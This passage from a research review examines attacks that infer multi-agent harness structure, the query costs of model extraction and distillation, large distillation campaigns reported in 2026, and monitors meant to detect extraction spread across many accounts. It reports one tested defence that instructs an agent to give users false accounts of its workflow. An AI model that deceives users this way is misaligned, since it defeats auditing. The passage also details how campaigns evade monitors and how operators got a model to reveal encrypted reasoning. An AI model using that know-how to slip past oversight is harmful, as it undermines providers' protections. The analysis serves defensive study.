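On average, the descriptions matched 83% of the harness that was running during the probe, but only 48% of the normal one. The published error rates imply that the normal and probed harnesses matched each other on only 44% of items, although the paper describes them as substantially consistent. The attack is therefore good at describing a run that the probe has changed. Some of that change may be ordinary variation, since an agent may not organise the same task identically twice. Comparing two normal runs would show how much, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

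A coding agent then built working copies from the descriptions and refined them. Using the same underlying model as the originals, the refined copies came within about 2% of the originals' performance, but their harnesses matched the originals' on only 54% of components. Combining the first and refined versions raised the match to 66%.

As with MASLeak's copies, most of this performance may come from the model. On three other sets of tasks, the first copies did better than the model alone by 6.7% on average. Individual results ranged from 12% worse to 27% better, and the copies showed no gain on the easiest set because the model alone already solved every task.

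### What ordinary answers can't settle

Different harnesses, like different prompts, can produce the same answer. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system of four agents and a pruned version with three both return 49 for the same arithmetic problem. An outsider couldn't tell from that answer how many agents there were.

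An attacker may not need the true structure if a substitute works. *AgentXRay* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a chain of agents and tools whose outputs resemble the target's, using only ordinary input-output pairs. Average similarity was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.339 for an earlier search method and 0.292 for Claude Opus 4.5 on its own. This is an improvement, but far from a faithful copy. The method also builds only chains, even if the target's agents are connected differently.

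### How the three attacks compare

| | CIA | WebWeaver | *Agent Harness Distillation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries and final answers | Control of one agent, the list of participants and labelled conversations | A local copy of the agent, choice of model, and responses |
| Target | Links and their direction | Links without direction | Roles, tools, coordination and other parts of the harness |
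| Queries | Total not reported; several variations of each task | Total not reported; the passive version sends none | Total not reported; several runs of each task |
| Main result | Average AUC of 0.87 | F1 of 0.87–1.00 active, 0.79–0.82 passive | 83% match with the probed harness, 48% with the normal one |
| Realism | Needs only a customer's access, but the replies are conspicuous | Plausible in a shared project, but not for an ordinary customer | Tests real products, but assumes that local logs and prompts stay hidden |

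The assumption that prompts are hidden from the attacker is doubtful. An attacker who can choose the underlying model might choose one that runs on their own computers, and would then see every prompt the harness sends to it. The results are more relevant to a service that keeps both the harness and the model on its own servers.

Without query counts, it is also hard to judge what each attack would cost or how much of its success comes from pooling. None of the three papers shows how accuracy changes as the attacker collects more responses.

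### Systems that change their topology

CIA should also work on a system that chooses its topology before each task and then keeps it, because the three design methods in its tests tailor the graph to the task. But the attack learns from several variations of each task, and if those led to different topologies, it would compare outputs from systems with different links. A system that changes its links while working would be even harder to map, since CIA describes only one graph.

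WebWeaver's classifier could still recognise senders after the links between agents change, but a map assembled over time might combine links that never existed at the same time. The passive version also relies on the target's topology resembling those it learned from.

Of the three, only *Agent Harness Distillation* is designed for harnesses that exist for a single run. Its results suggest that broad habits, such as when an agent uses helpers, are easier to recover than the exact arrangement for a given task. *FlowSteer* (2026) describes a similar limit for systems in which a planner designs the workflow. When such a system was asked which expert perspectives it needed, its answers revealed roles close to the planner's real ones. A pilot study also inferred the subtasks and their dependencies from the final answer, but its goal was only an approximation.

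### Defences

Wu and colleagues don't test any defence against CIA, but He and colleagues designed one called MIRAGE. The agents work over the real topology, while the system rewrites any outputs an outsider might see to suggest a different one. With topologies from G-Designer, MIRAGE held CIA's AUC to 0.64–0.68, compared with 0.76–0.86 in the original tests without a defence. Simple warnings, or markers around the user's input, left the AUC at 0.70–0.81. MIRAGE works only if the system controls everything the attacker sees.

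Cheung and colleagues assume that the real messages have already leaked, so they add fake links that carry plausible but unnecessary messages. Three fake links cut CIA's F1 score from over 0.87 to 0.62 and used about 1,000 extra tokens. Attackers who tried to filter out the fake messages scored around 0.50, because they also discarded real ones. In 16 of 18 settings, the results ruled out an accuracy loss of more than five percentage points from the defence. Cheung and colleagues haven't tested the defence on topologies that change at run time.

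An attacker can find every real link and still get a lower score by also reporting fake ones. For example, if a chain has four real links and the attacker reports all four plus three fake ones, the F1 score is only 0.73. The attacker's difficulty is telling the real links from the fake ones.

When Xiong and colleagues removed agents' names from messages, the score of an attack based on MASLeak, which prompts agents to name their neighbours, fell to nearly zero. WebWeaver still worked because it doesn't rely on names. A safety filter on the other agents was also unreliable, as the active attack still scored 0.72 to 1.00. Rewriting every message in a common style would be a more direct defence, though the agents' different roles might still identify them.

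*Agent Harness Distillation* tests a standing instruction that tells the agent to give a plausible but false account of its workflow when asked. The false accounts differ, so pooling them doesn't bring the attacker closer to the truth. With the instruction in place, the average match between what the attacker inferred and the actual harness fell from 83% to 48%, while task accuracy barely changed. The instruction was much less effective for one agent, Hermes running on DeepSeek-V4, where the match was still 78%.

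This defence also deceives honest users. Someone may have a good reason to ask what a coding agent did to their files, and under this instruction the agent would lie. The paper acknowledges the conflict between secrecy and auditing, and suggests, but doesn't test, cryptographic proofs that would show an agent followed certain rules without revealing how it works.

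## How many queries does copying a model take, and do many accounts reduce the number?

Copying a model can take from a few dozen queries to many millions, depending on the model and on how much each answer reveals. An attacker can reduce the number by choosing queries well, and training several student models can help the attacker choose them. Spreading the queries over many accounts saves time and makes each account look less busy, but it doesn't reduce the total. The largest campaign reported in 2026 involved more than 150 million exchanges.

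### Exact copies of simple models

Because each probability from a logistic regression gives the attacker one linear equation, *d* + 1 well-chosen queries recover a model with *d* inputs exactly. Suppose the clinic has a very simple diabetes model with two inputs, whether the patient smokes and whether a parent had diabetes. Three invented patients are enough to copy it:

| Smokes | Parent had diabetes | Probability *p* | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | What the attacker learns |
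|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.269 | −1 | The constant is −1 |
| Yes | No | 0.500 | 0 | The weight for smoking is 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.731 | 1 | The weight for a parent's diabetes is 2 |

The queries are well chosen if no equation follows from the others, so sending the first patient twice would waste a query. The result is the same whether one account sends all three queries or three accounts send one each. Two accounts with one query each would fail however closely they cooperated, because two equations can't determine three unknowns.

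A model that covers more diseases doesn't need more queries if the service returns a probability for each disease. Say the model chooses between 50 diseases, each with its own weights and constant. For disease *i* and a reference disease *c*,

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_c}=(w_i-w_c)\cdot x+(\beta_i-\beta_c)$$

With 20 inputs, the attacker has to find 1,029 differences between weights and between constants. But each answer supplies 49 equations, so 21 queries are still enough.

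If the service returns only "diabetes" or "no diabetes", each answer reveals at most one bit. The attacker can learn only the relative sizes of the weights and constant, since doubling them all doesn't change any diagnosis. For a model with 20 inputs, that means finding 20 ratios, which takes at least 400 answers to get each ratio to 20 binary digits if the attacker knows nothing about them beforehand. If the answers include probabilities, 21 are enough.

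### The part of a language model that researchers recovered

Nobody can solve for a large language model's parameters in this way from ordinary answers. The model has billions of parameters or more and many nonlinear layers, and different sets of parameters can produce identical outputs. Commercial services also usually return text with few or no probabilities. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, this rules out distillation in its original sense, in which a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Developers instead train the student to predict the text of the teacher's answers.

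*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) makes the same distinction for lawmakers. Stealing a leading model means obtaining the file that contains its parameters, which is probably several terabytes. Distillation can't obtain that file, but it can let a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. The student usually begins as the developer's own model, and the copied answers are extra training data.

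Researchers have, however, recovered one layer of some commercial models almost exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*(*x*), into a score for each of the *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary:

$$z(x)=W\,g(x)$$

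Here *W* is a table of *V* × *h* parameters. A model may score about 50,000 tokens, but it computes all those scores from the same *h* numbers, so they can vary in only *h* independent ways. An attacker can collect lists of scores for different prompts until every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is *h*, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The attacker can also recover *W* from these lists, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect any output.

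Even this attack took many queries. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, though customers could adjust which tokens those were. If each query reveals about four new scores, reading 50,000 scores takes about 12,500 queries, and doing so for 1,024 prompts takes about 13 million. The attack was cheap because the queries were very short. Carlini and colleagues also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000.

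OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Among other remedies, the paper proposes stopping customers from both adjusting tokens' scores and viewing probabilities in the same query. The attack never recovered the earlier layers, which do most of the computation behind an answer, so an attacker who wanted the model's abilities would still have had to train a student model.

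### Choosing informative queries

Most extraction attacks train a student, and the number of queries they need depends heavily on which ones the attacker sends. Suppose the clinic's model diagnoses diabetes whenever a patient's blood sugar exceeds a cut-off somewhere between 4 and 14, and returns only the diagnosis. An attacker who tries random values needs about 2,000 queries before the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" averages 0.01. An attacker who always tries the middle of the remaining range needs ten queries to narrow the gap that far.

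Realistic models rarely have one cut-off to search for, but it still helps to ask about cases that earlier answers haven't settled. One way to find them is to train several students on the answers so far and look for inputs on which they disagree. If a share *v_k* of the students choose label *k*, their disagreement in bits is

$$H=-\sum_k v_k\log_2 v_k$$

With five students, a unanimous vote scores 0, a 4–1 split 0.72 and a 3–2 split 0.97. The attacker would therefore query the target on the patient on whom the students split 3–2.

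Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Army of Thieves*. They trained student models of varying complexity and sent the target the images for which the group's predictions were uncertain. They added the images with the most confident predictions to the training data without querying the target. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, their attack did at least 3% better than the basic versions of earlier methods.

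This gain comes from using several models, but the extra models belong to the attacker, so adding a fifth student takes more computing time but no more queries. It helps only if the students make different mistakes. When they all confidently give the same wrong label, the attacker adds that label to the training data without querying the target for the right one.

A 3% gain also doesn't show how many queries the attack would save at equal accuracy, but earlier results from Jagielski and colleagues allow a rough estimate. When they trained an ordinary student on CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 73.5% with 1,000 queries to 86.5% with 4,000, or about 6.5 points per doubling. In that range, an ordinary student would need about 1.4 times as many queries to gain three points. It could need considerably more near the top of the curve, where accuracy rises slowly.

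Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries much further without adding any students. They trained one student on unlabelled images as well as the target's answers. It reached 88.0% with 250 queries, beating the ordinary student with a sixteenth as many queries. An attacker with plenty of unlabelled data might therefore gain more from a better training method than from a committee of students.

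With language models, an attacker can also try to get more information from each answer. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained copies of one student model on two versions of a stronger model's work, one with the full reasoning and one with only the summaries and final answers that customers see. The student trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, which would explain why attackers try so hard to obtain hidden reasoning.

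Some answers can also be reused. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), such campaigns are sometimes meant to collect tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. The attacker needs one exchange to get a task, and the student can then attempt it any number of times. Reuse saves fewer queries if the attacker also has the target grade the attempts, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did, because every grade takes another exchange.

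### Total queries, queries per account and elapsed time

Someone who claims that many agents make extraction more efficient could mean that they need fewer queries, that each account sends fewer, or that the attack finishes sooner. Let *Q* be the total number of queries, *m* the number of accounts and *r* the number of queries each account can send per day. Then

$$\text{queries per account}=\frac{Q}{m},\qquad \text{days needed}=\frac{Q}{mr}$$

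For an attack that needs a million queries, with a limit of 1,000 per account per day, the figures are:

| Accounts | Total queries | Queries per account | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The student learns the same amount in every row, because its training doesn't depend on which account received each answer. At a fixed price per query, the attacker also pays the same amount. But the attack may only be worth attempting if it can be done quickly, since a copy that takes 1,000 days to make would be badly out of date.

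Sending queries in parallel can even increase the total, because the attacker can't use early answers to choose later queries. In the blood-sugar example, an attacker who waits for each answer needs ten queries, while one who sends everything at once needs 1,023 evenly spaced queries for the same precision. The attacker can also send 31 queries, wait, and then send another 31 within the interval that the first answers identify, for a total of 62. For the logistic regression, sending everything at once takes no extra queries, since the attacker can choose them all in advance.

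Poor coordination wastes queries too. Suppose ten agents each pick 1,000 patients at random from the same list of 10,000, without checking what the others have picked. They cover only about 6,500 different patients. If the target always gives the same answer to the same question, they waste about 35% of their queries, while a single agent working through the list would waste none.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

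Public reports of large distillation campaigns give some of these numbers but rarely all of them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models. In a June letter to US senators, it accused operators affiliated with the technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic attributed an even larger number of exchanges to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

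OpenAI also reported a campaign in September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The figures below for that campaign come from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

| Alleged operator | Target | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Claude | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
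| Alibaba | Claude | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba | Claude | May to July | Over 151 million | Total not given | Unknown |
| Alibaba, at the peak | Claude | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | OpenAI's models | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 prompts | 4,000 | 4 |

The two totals for Alibaba overlap in time and may include some of the same exchanges, so adding them together would be a mistake.

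The February figures show that the many accounts served to save time. If an exchange took a minute and an account could handle only one at a time, a single account would have needed about 30 years to complete 16 million exchanges, while 24,000 accounts working at once would have needed about 11 hours. The real campaigns were surely less regular, but one account could hardly have done the same job.

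The average of 670 exchanges per account also combines companies with very different usage. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic writes that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot averaged more than 3,400 exchanges per account, at least five times the overall average. The accounts may also have carried much more traffic than these exchanges, since one reseller managed over 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

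A larger campaign does not necessarily need more accounts. At the peak of the campaign attributed to Alibaba, the average account sent more queries in one day than the average account in the February campaigns sent in total, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how much an attacker has collected.

At the other extreme, the accounts in OpenAI's case averaged two prompts a day, which is probably fewer than many ordinary customers send, so a limit on each account would have been useless. A pattern shared by thousands of users revealed the campaign. Johnson reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The total number of prompts isn't public.

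The campaign also targeted the models' reasoning, not just their ordinary answers. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning before passing it to customers, but the operators found a way to have a model write out encrypted reasoning from another conversation in plain text. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. If full reasoning is better training data than a summary, as OpenAI's experiment suggests, one of these prompts could be more useful than an ordinary one. But nobody has published how many ordinary prompts it would be worth, so comparing this campaign with Alibaba's by the number of prompts alone would be misleading.

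OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence and wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. Anthropic gave somewhat more detail about its February accusations, describing matching internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these matches because Anthropic hasn't released the underlying records.

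### Answers that other people pay for

A developer may be able to buy logs of other people's queries instead of sending its own. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models to Chinese students, academics, programmers and hobbyists, who can't get it officially. Some of the resellers, known as transfer stations, log the customers' requests and the models' replies and sell the logs to AI developers as training data. Customers can pay 70–90% less than the official price, partly because the resellers also earn money from the logs.

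The target model still answers every query in those logs, so using them doesn't reduce the total. But the developer gets the answers without choosing the questions, opening accounts or paying the full price. These questions are probably less efficient than ones picked by a committee of student models, since many people ask about the same things, but they closely match what the student's future customers will want to know.

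The Jerusalem Post reports a similar allegation against Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic says both companies passed live conversations with their own customers, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on its replies. If this is true, the companies may have sent customers' private details to Anthropic and then used them to train a later version of the same chatbot or a different model.

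### Learning from several models

In a joint advisory issued on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. The agencies allege that the companies have together taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that they spread their queries over several providers partly to avoid detection.

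This is pooling in a different sense, because a student would learn from the answers of several unrelated targets. It could work well if the targets have different strengths, so a developer might train a student on one model's code and another's writing. But the advisory doesn't compare a student that learned from several models with one that received the same number of answers from the best of them. Interconnects warns that a teacher's outputs can unexpectedly make a student worse, so adding a teacher won't always help.

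At least one timeline in the advisory also can't be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 had come out in January 2025, though DeepSeek could have used the newer models to train later versions. The error doesn't refute the broader accusation, which the companies' own reports separately support, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details about particular models.

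### How much does distillation explain?

The accused companies have given few public answers. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded by publication, and AsiaOne reported that Alibaba did not immediately reply to a request for comment in June. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

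The officials are right about distillation. Anthropic itself calls it widely used and legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic complains that competitors distilled its models without permission, breaking its terms of service and using false accounts to get around its regional restrictions. People who accept that the campaigns happened still disagree about whether the copied answers made much difference to the student models.

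The three US agencies hold the strongest view, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' AI development. They argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that every new generation of American models lets Chinese developers secure further gains.

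Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, finds strong evidence that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models. But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they have kept up, and points to innovation by Chinese researchers and other ways of acquiring trade secrets. She testified in April, before the reports about Alibaba.

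Interconnects, a newsletter whose author worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimates the effect of the February campaigns. It calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model the size of DeepSeek's. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. One important stage of Olmo 3's later training used 20 billion, so the two companies could have collected enough to improve their models meaningfully.

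That estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed length of each exchange. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 33 billion tokens, and a developer might discard much of that as repetitive or poor. The newsletter still concludes that distillation wasn't crucial to the companies' later training. That conclusion may not hold for Alibaba, whose alleged 151 million exchanges are about nine times as many as Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined.

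A better argument for doubt is that developers now train their best models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to make its own attempts at a task and learn from the results. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. Distillation would still help, because a developer could copy the tasks or have the target model grade the attempts, but the developer would also need good training methods and many chips.

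There is very little public evidence about the student models. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that MiniMax valued the answers, but not of how much they improved its model. The agencies write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but they don't give a measure of the benefit either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) records one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which is at least consistent with the agencies' claim.

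Nobody has published how often any of these students agrees with its alleged teacher, or how that agreement changed as the developer collected more answers. Similar benchmark scores wouldn't show that one model copied the other, since two models can reach the same score with different training data. OpenAI's experiment comes closest to measuring this, but it compares two kinds of copied material and lacks a comparison student trained without either.

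A developer could measure the benefit of copied answers by training the same model twice, once with those answers and once with an equal amount of data from another source, such as its own model. Only the accused companies have what they need to do this for the models in dispute. Outsiders may get weaker evidence from the companies' next models. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences have reduced the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If the next models fall further behind, Claude's answers may have mattered a good deal, though a shortage of chips could have the same effect. If they don't, the developers may have needed those answers less than the agencies believe, or may have found another model to copy.

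## Can a provider detect extraction spread over many accounts?

A provider can sometimes detect that a group of accounts is copying its model, even if each account looks ordinary. In the most thorough test so far, a monitor that saw only the queries caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks. But the attacker controlled at least a tenth of the accounts in that test, and no version of the monitor was usable when the attacker's share was 2.5% or less. The monitor also raised alarms about customers who were only testing the model.

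### Why it isn't enough to check each account

Suppose 10% of the questions that doctors send to the clinic's model are about diabetes. An attacker who wants to copy that part of the model uses 50 accounts, each sending 33 questions a week, and makes 20% of them about diabetes. If *p* is the normal share, *q* the attacker's share, *m* the number of accounts and *n* the number of queries from each, the excess in standard deviations is

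$$z=(q-p)\sqrt{\frac{mn}{p(1-p)}}$$

For one account this is 1.9, which is unremarkable. The account sends six or seven diabetes questions, and about 4% of ordinary accounts would send seven or more by chance. For all 50 accounts together it is 13.5, which is far too large to be chance, but the provider doesn't know which 50 accounts to add up.

Monitors that check one account at a time can do badly even when the attacker uses only one account. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tried PRADA, an older monitor designed for image models, on text queries. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of ordinary users.

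### Looking for accounts that shift together

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, describes a monitor that searches for the group. It converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning and combines them into a topic profile for each account. It then subtracts the profile that the previous four weeks of traffic would predict, along with any shift that all accounts share that week. This leaves a list of numbers *y* that describes how the account deviates from normal. For each pair of accounts *a* and *b*, the monitor computes

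$$R_{ab}=\frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 if both deviate in the same direction and close to 0 if their deviations are unrelated. The monitor picks out the group of accounts that most strongly deviate together and scores how concentrated their queries are. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in nearly all past weeks.

Khilar's original version didn't divide by the lengths of *y_a* and *y_b*, so a single user who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the result. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction of each account's deviation. If half of an account's queries are ordinary, its deviation is smaller but still points the same way, so the direction-only version can group it with the others.

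### Results on real chat logs

Khilar tested the monitor on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, treating each internet address as an account. In each test, 50 simulated accounts replaced real ones and sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, with each account sending as many as a typical user. The plain campaign used maths problems from a public dataset. An alarm counted as a detection only if the monitor raised no alarm for the same accounts without the campaign.

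Khilar designed the monitor using 24 weeks of logs, so the results for those weeks are too optimistic. Khilar then ran the finished monitor once on 17 later weeks, and those results are better evidence. The third version in the table scores several candidate groups instead of one.

| What the accounts sent | Original version | Direction only | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (plain campaign) | 86% | 100% | 97% |
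| Half maths problems, half ordinary queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Queries as close as possible to ordinary traffic | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| A public maths test, run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| The same test, run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of plain campaigns in the development weeks, so looking for groups is a large improvement. The direction-only version is clearly the best of the three. On the half-ordinary campaign, it reached 89% when a different language model produced the topic profiles, and 96% when it examined all of a week's active accounts instead of a sample.

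The 86–100% figure applies only to maths. In the development weeks, the original version caught 93% of campaigns that used maths problems and 62% of those that used coding problems, but only 1% of those that covered a broad mix of subjects. A developer who wants a broad range of skills from a model may therefore be much harder to catch than one who wants a single skill.

The false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, because Khilar tested many samples of accounts from each week and all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks. Even a correct alarm identifies only part of a campaign. In the development weeks, the original version flagged only 12–31% of the attacker's accounts, although 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker.

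### Ordinary users set the limit

Ordinary users can also appear coordinated. A drug recall might lead hundreds of doctors to ask the clinic's model the same thing on the same day. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group each week will therefore always find one, even when there is no extraction campaign. Khilar's central idea is that a monitor can detect a campaign only if the accounts in it are more coordinated than any group of ordinary users.

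Suppose the highest score among ordinary groups stays at or below *B* in 99% of weeks. A monitor that allows false alarms in 1% of weeks must set its threshold at *B*, so it detects only campaigns that score above *B*. This result is useful because a provider can measure *B* from ordinary traffic without having seen a campaign, although, as Khilar admits, it is little more than the definition of a threshold. The provider needs to repeat the measurement because coordination among ordinary accounts can change. It was 1.14 times what chance would produce in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later weeks.

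Khilar also proves that detection is nearly impossible if ordinary groups often behave exactly like the campaign. Let α be the false-alarm rate the provider allows, and π the share of ordinary weeks in which such a group appears. Then

$$\Pr(\text{detection})\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

Suppose that in 20 weeks out of 100, a group of medical students sends exactly the queries an extraction campaign would send, and the provider allows a false alarm in one week out of 100. The monitor can then raise an alarm in at most one of the students' 20 weeks, or 5%. A real campaign sends the same queries, so the monitor catches it at most 5% of the time.

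| How often a matching ordinary group appears | Most it can detect at 1% false alarms | Most it can detect at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of weeks | 2% | 10% |
| 20% of weeks | 5% | 25% |
| 5% of weeks | 20% | No limit |
| 1% of weeks | No limit | No limit |

The bound is severe only if matching groups are much more common than the false alarms a provider will accept, and it assumes an exact match. The most worrying case is a service that passes its own customers' requests to another company's model, as Anthropic alleges some Chinese developers did, because those requests come from ordinary users. Khilar didn't simulate such a service. A provider might still detect one, for example if a single account mixed several people's conversations.

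If a campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the provider can detect it by watching for longer. With independent weeks, the best possible test needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks, where *D* measures how much evidence an average week provides. For α = 1% and *D* = 0.5, this is about nine weeks, and halving *D* doubles it. But a provider that simply repeats a weekly test will collect false alarms. At 2% a week, the chance of at least one in 16 weeks is about 28%, and in Khilar's later weeks about a quarter of runs without a campaign had one. A stricter test, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took three weeks to catch plain campaigns.

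### What escaping detection costs an attacker

Khilar also measured how much a student model improved when trained on each campaign's answers. The student was SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model that initially solved only 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Training on 3,000 answers from the plain campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, and the half-ordinary campaign raised it by 7.6. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by only 4.4 points, 42% of the plain campaign's gain.

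This result is encouraging for providers but fragile. The test had 400 problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 problems, and Khilar trained the student only twice on each campaign. The result also depends on the student not already having the skill. A stronger student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from only 100 maths queries, and it learned just as much from campaigns that looked more like ordinary traffic. The developers accused in 2026 already had capable models, so for many skills they may have been closer to this second case.

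Detection can also come too late. The direction-only version usually caught the plain campaign in its first week, but by then the campaign had collected enough answers to improve the small student by 8.8 points. Early detection would do more to limit a campaign that needs months to collect its data.

### Where the monitor fails

The most serious limitation is that no version Khilar tested combined useful detection with an acceptable false-alarm rate when the attacker held 2.5% of accounts or fewer. In the main test on the later weeks, the attacker held roughly 20–50%. Even the roughly 24,000 accounts behind the campaigns Anthropic reported in February would be under 2.5% of the total at a provider with more than 960,000 active accounts.

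The campaign still leaves a detectable signal at that scale. When Khilar gave the original version of the monitor the correct list of accounts, their combined score was above the threshold even with 50 attackers among 10,000 accounts. Without the list, the monitor no longer selected the right accounts because other groups ranked higher. Better selection might solve this, but Khilar's best attempt still had 5% false alarms. Dividing the accounts into small batches doesn't help either, since every detector failed in all 352 tests in which each batch contained only one of the attacker's accounts.

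A monitor that learns from past traffic can learn to treat a campaign as normal. When the calibration weeks already contained campaign traffic, the direction-only version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two versions caught almost nothing. Khilar suggests keeping an older copy of the reference data for comparison, but in one test this only partly restored detection, from 12% to 44%, and false alarms rose to 5.2%.

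The table also shows that customers running a public maths test from ten accounts set off the alarm as often as the plain campaign did. The monitor detects when a group of accounts changes subject together, but it can't determine how the group will use the answers. If a provider automatically banned flagged accounts, it would ban some customers who were evaluating its product.

Finally, WildChat contains consumer conversations, whereas large-scale copying often goes through the interfaces that businesses use. Business customers run scripts that send similar queries from several accounts, so their ordinary traffic is probably more coordinated than consumer traffic. That would make extraction campaigns harder to detect, but only providers have the logs to check this.

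### Comparing all the traffic at once

The method that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 skips the search for a group. It takes a batch of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, and tests whether the batch as a whole differs from past ordinary traffic. If *k* measures the similarity of two queries, *x* and *x′* are different queries from the batch, and *y* and *y′* are different queries from the reference traffic, the difference is

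$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The bars are averages over pairs. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is close to zero. In tests on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, the method had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Attacker's share of the queries | Batches detected |
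|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The method needs large batches. In a separate test on five of the combinations, it caught 74.4% of batches in which the attacker sent 5% of the queries when it examined 1,500 queries at a time, but only 1.2% when it examined 100. It also needs clean reference data. When 5% of the reference queries came from the attacker, it raised false alarms on 62.7% of ordinary batches.

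These results look much better than Khilar's, but the test was easier. Liu and colleagues drew the reference queries and the ordinary test queries from the same datasets, so ordinary traffic never changed. Khilar tested the method on WildChat, where people's interests change from week to week. In the development weeks, it caught 60% of plain campaigns and raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, at a setting meant to give 1%. With thresholds chosen afterwards to give both methods exactly 1% false alarms, it caught 58%, compared with 80% for Khilar's original version. The method also identifies only suspicious batches, so an investigator still has to find the accounts responsible.

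Liu and colleagues' results support the idea that evading detection makes the student model less accurate. In one of their tests, attacks adapted to the detector lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70–78%, but the student's accuracy also fell from 76% to 67%. The detector still caught every batch at shares of 10% or more.

### Identifying the software that sends the queries

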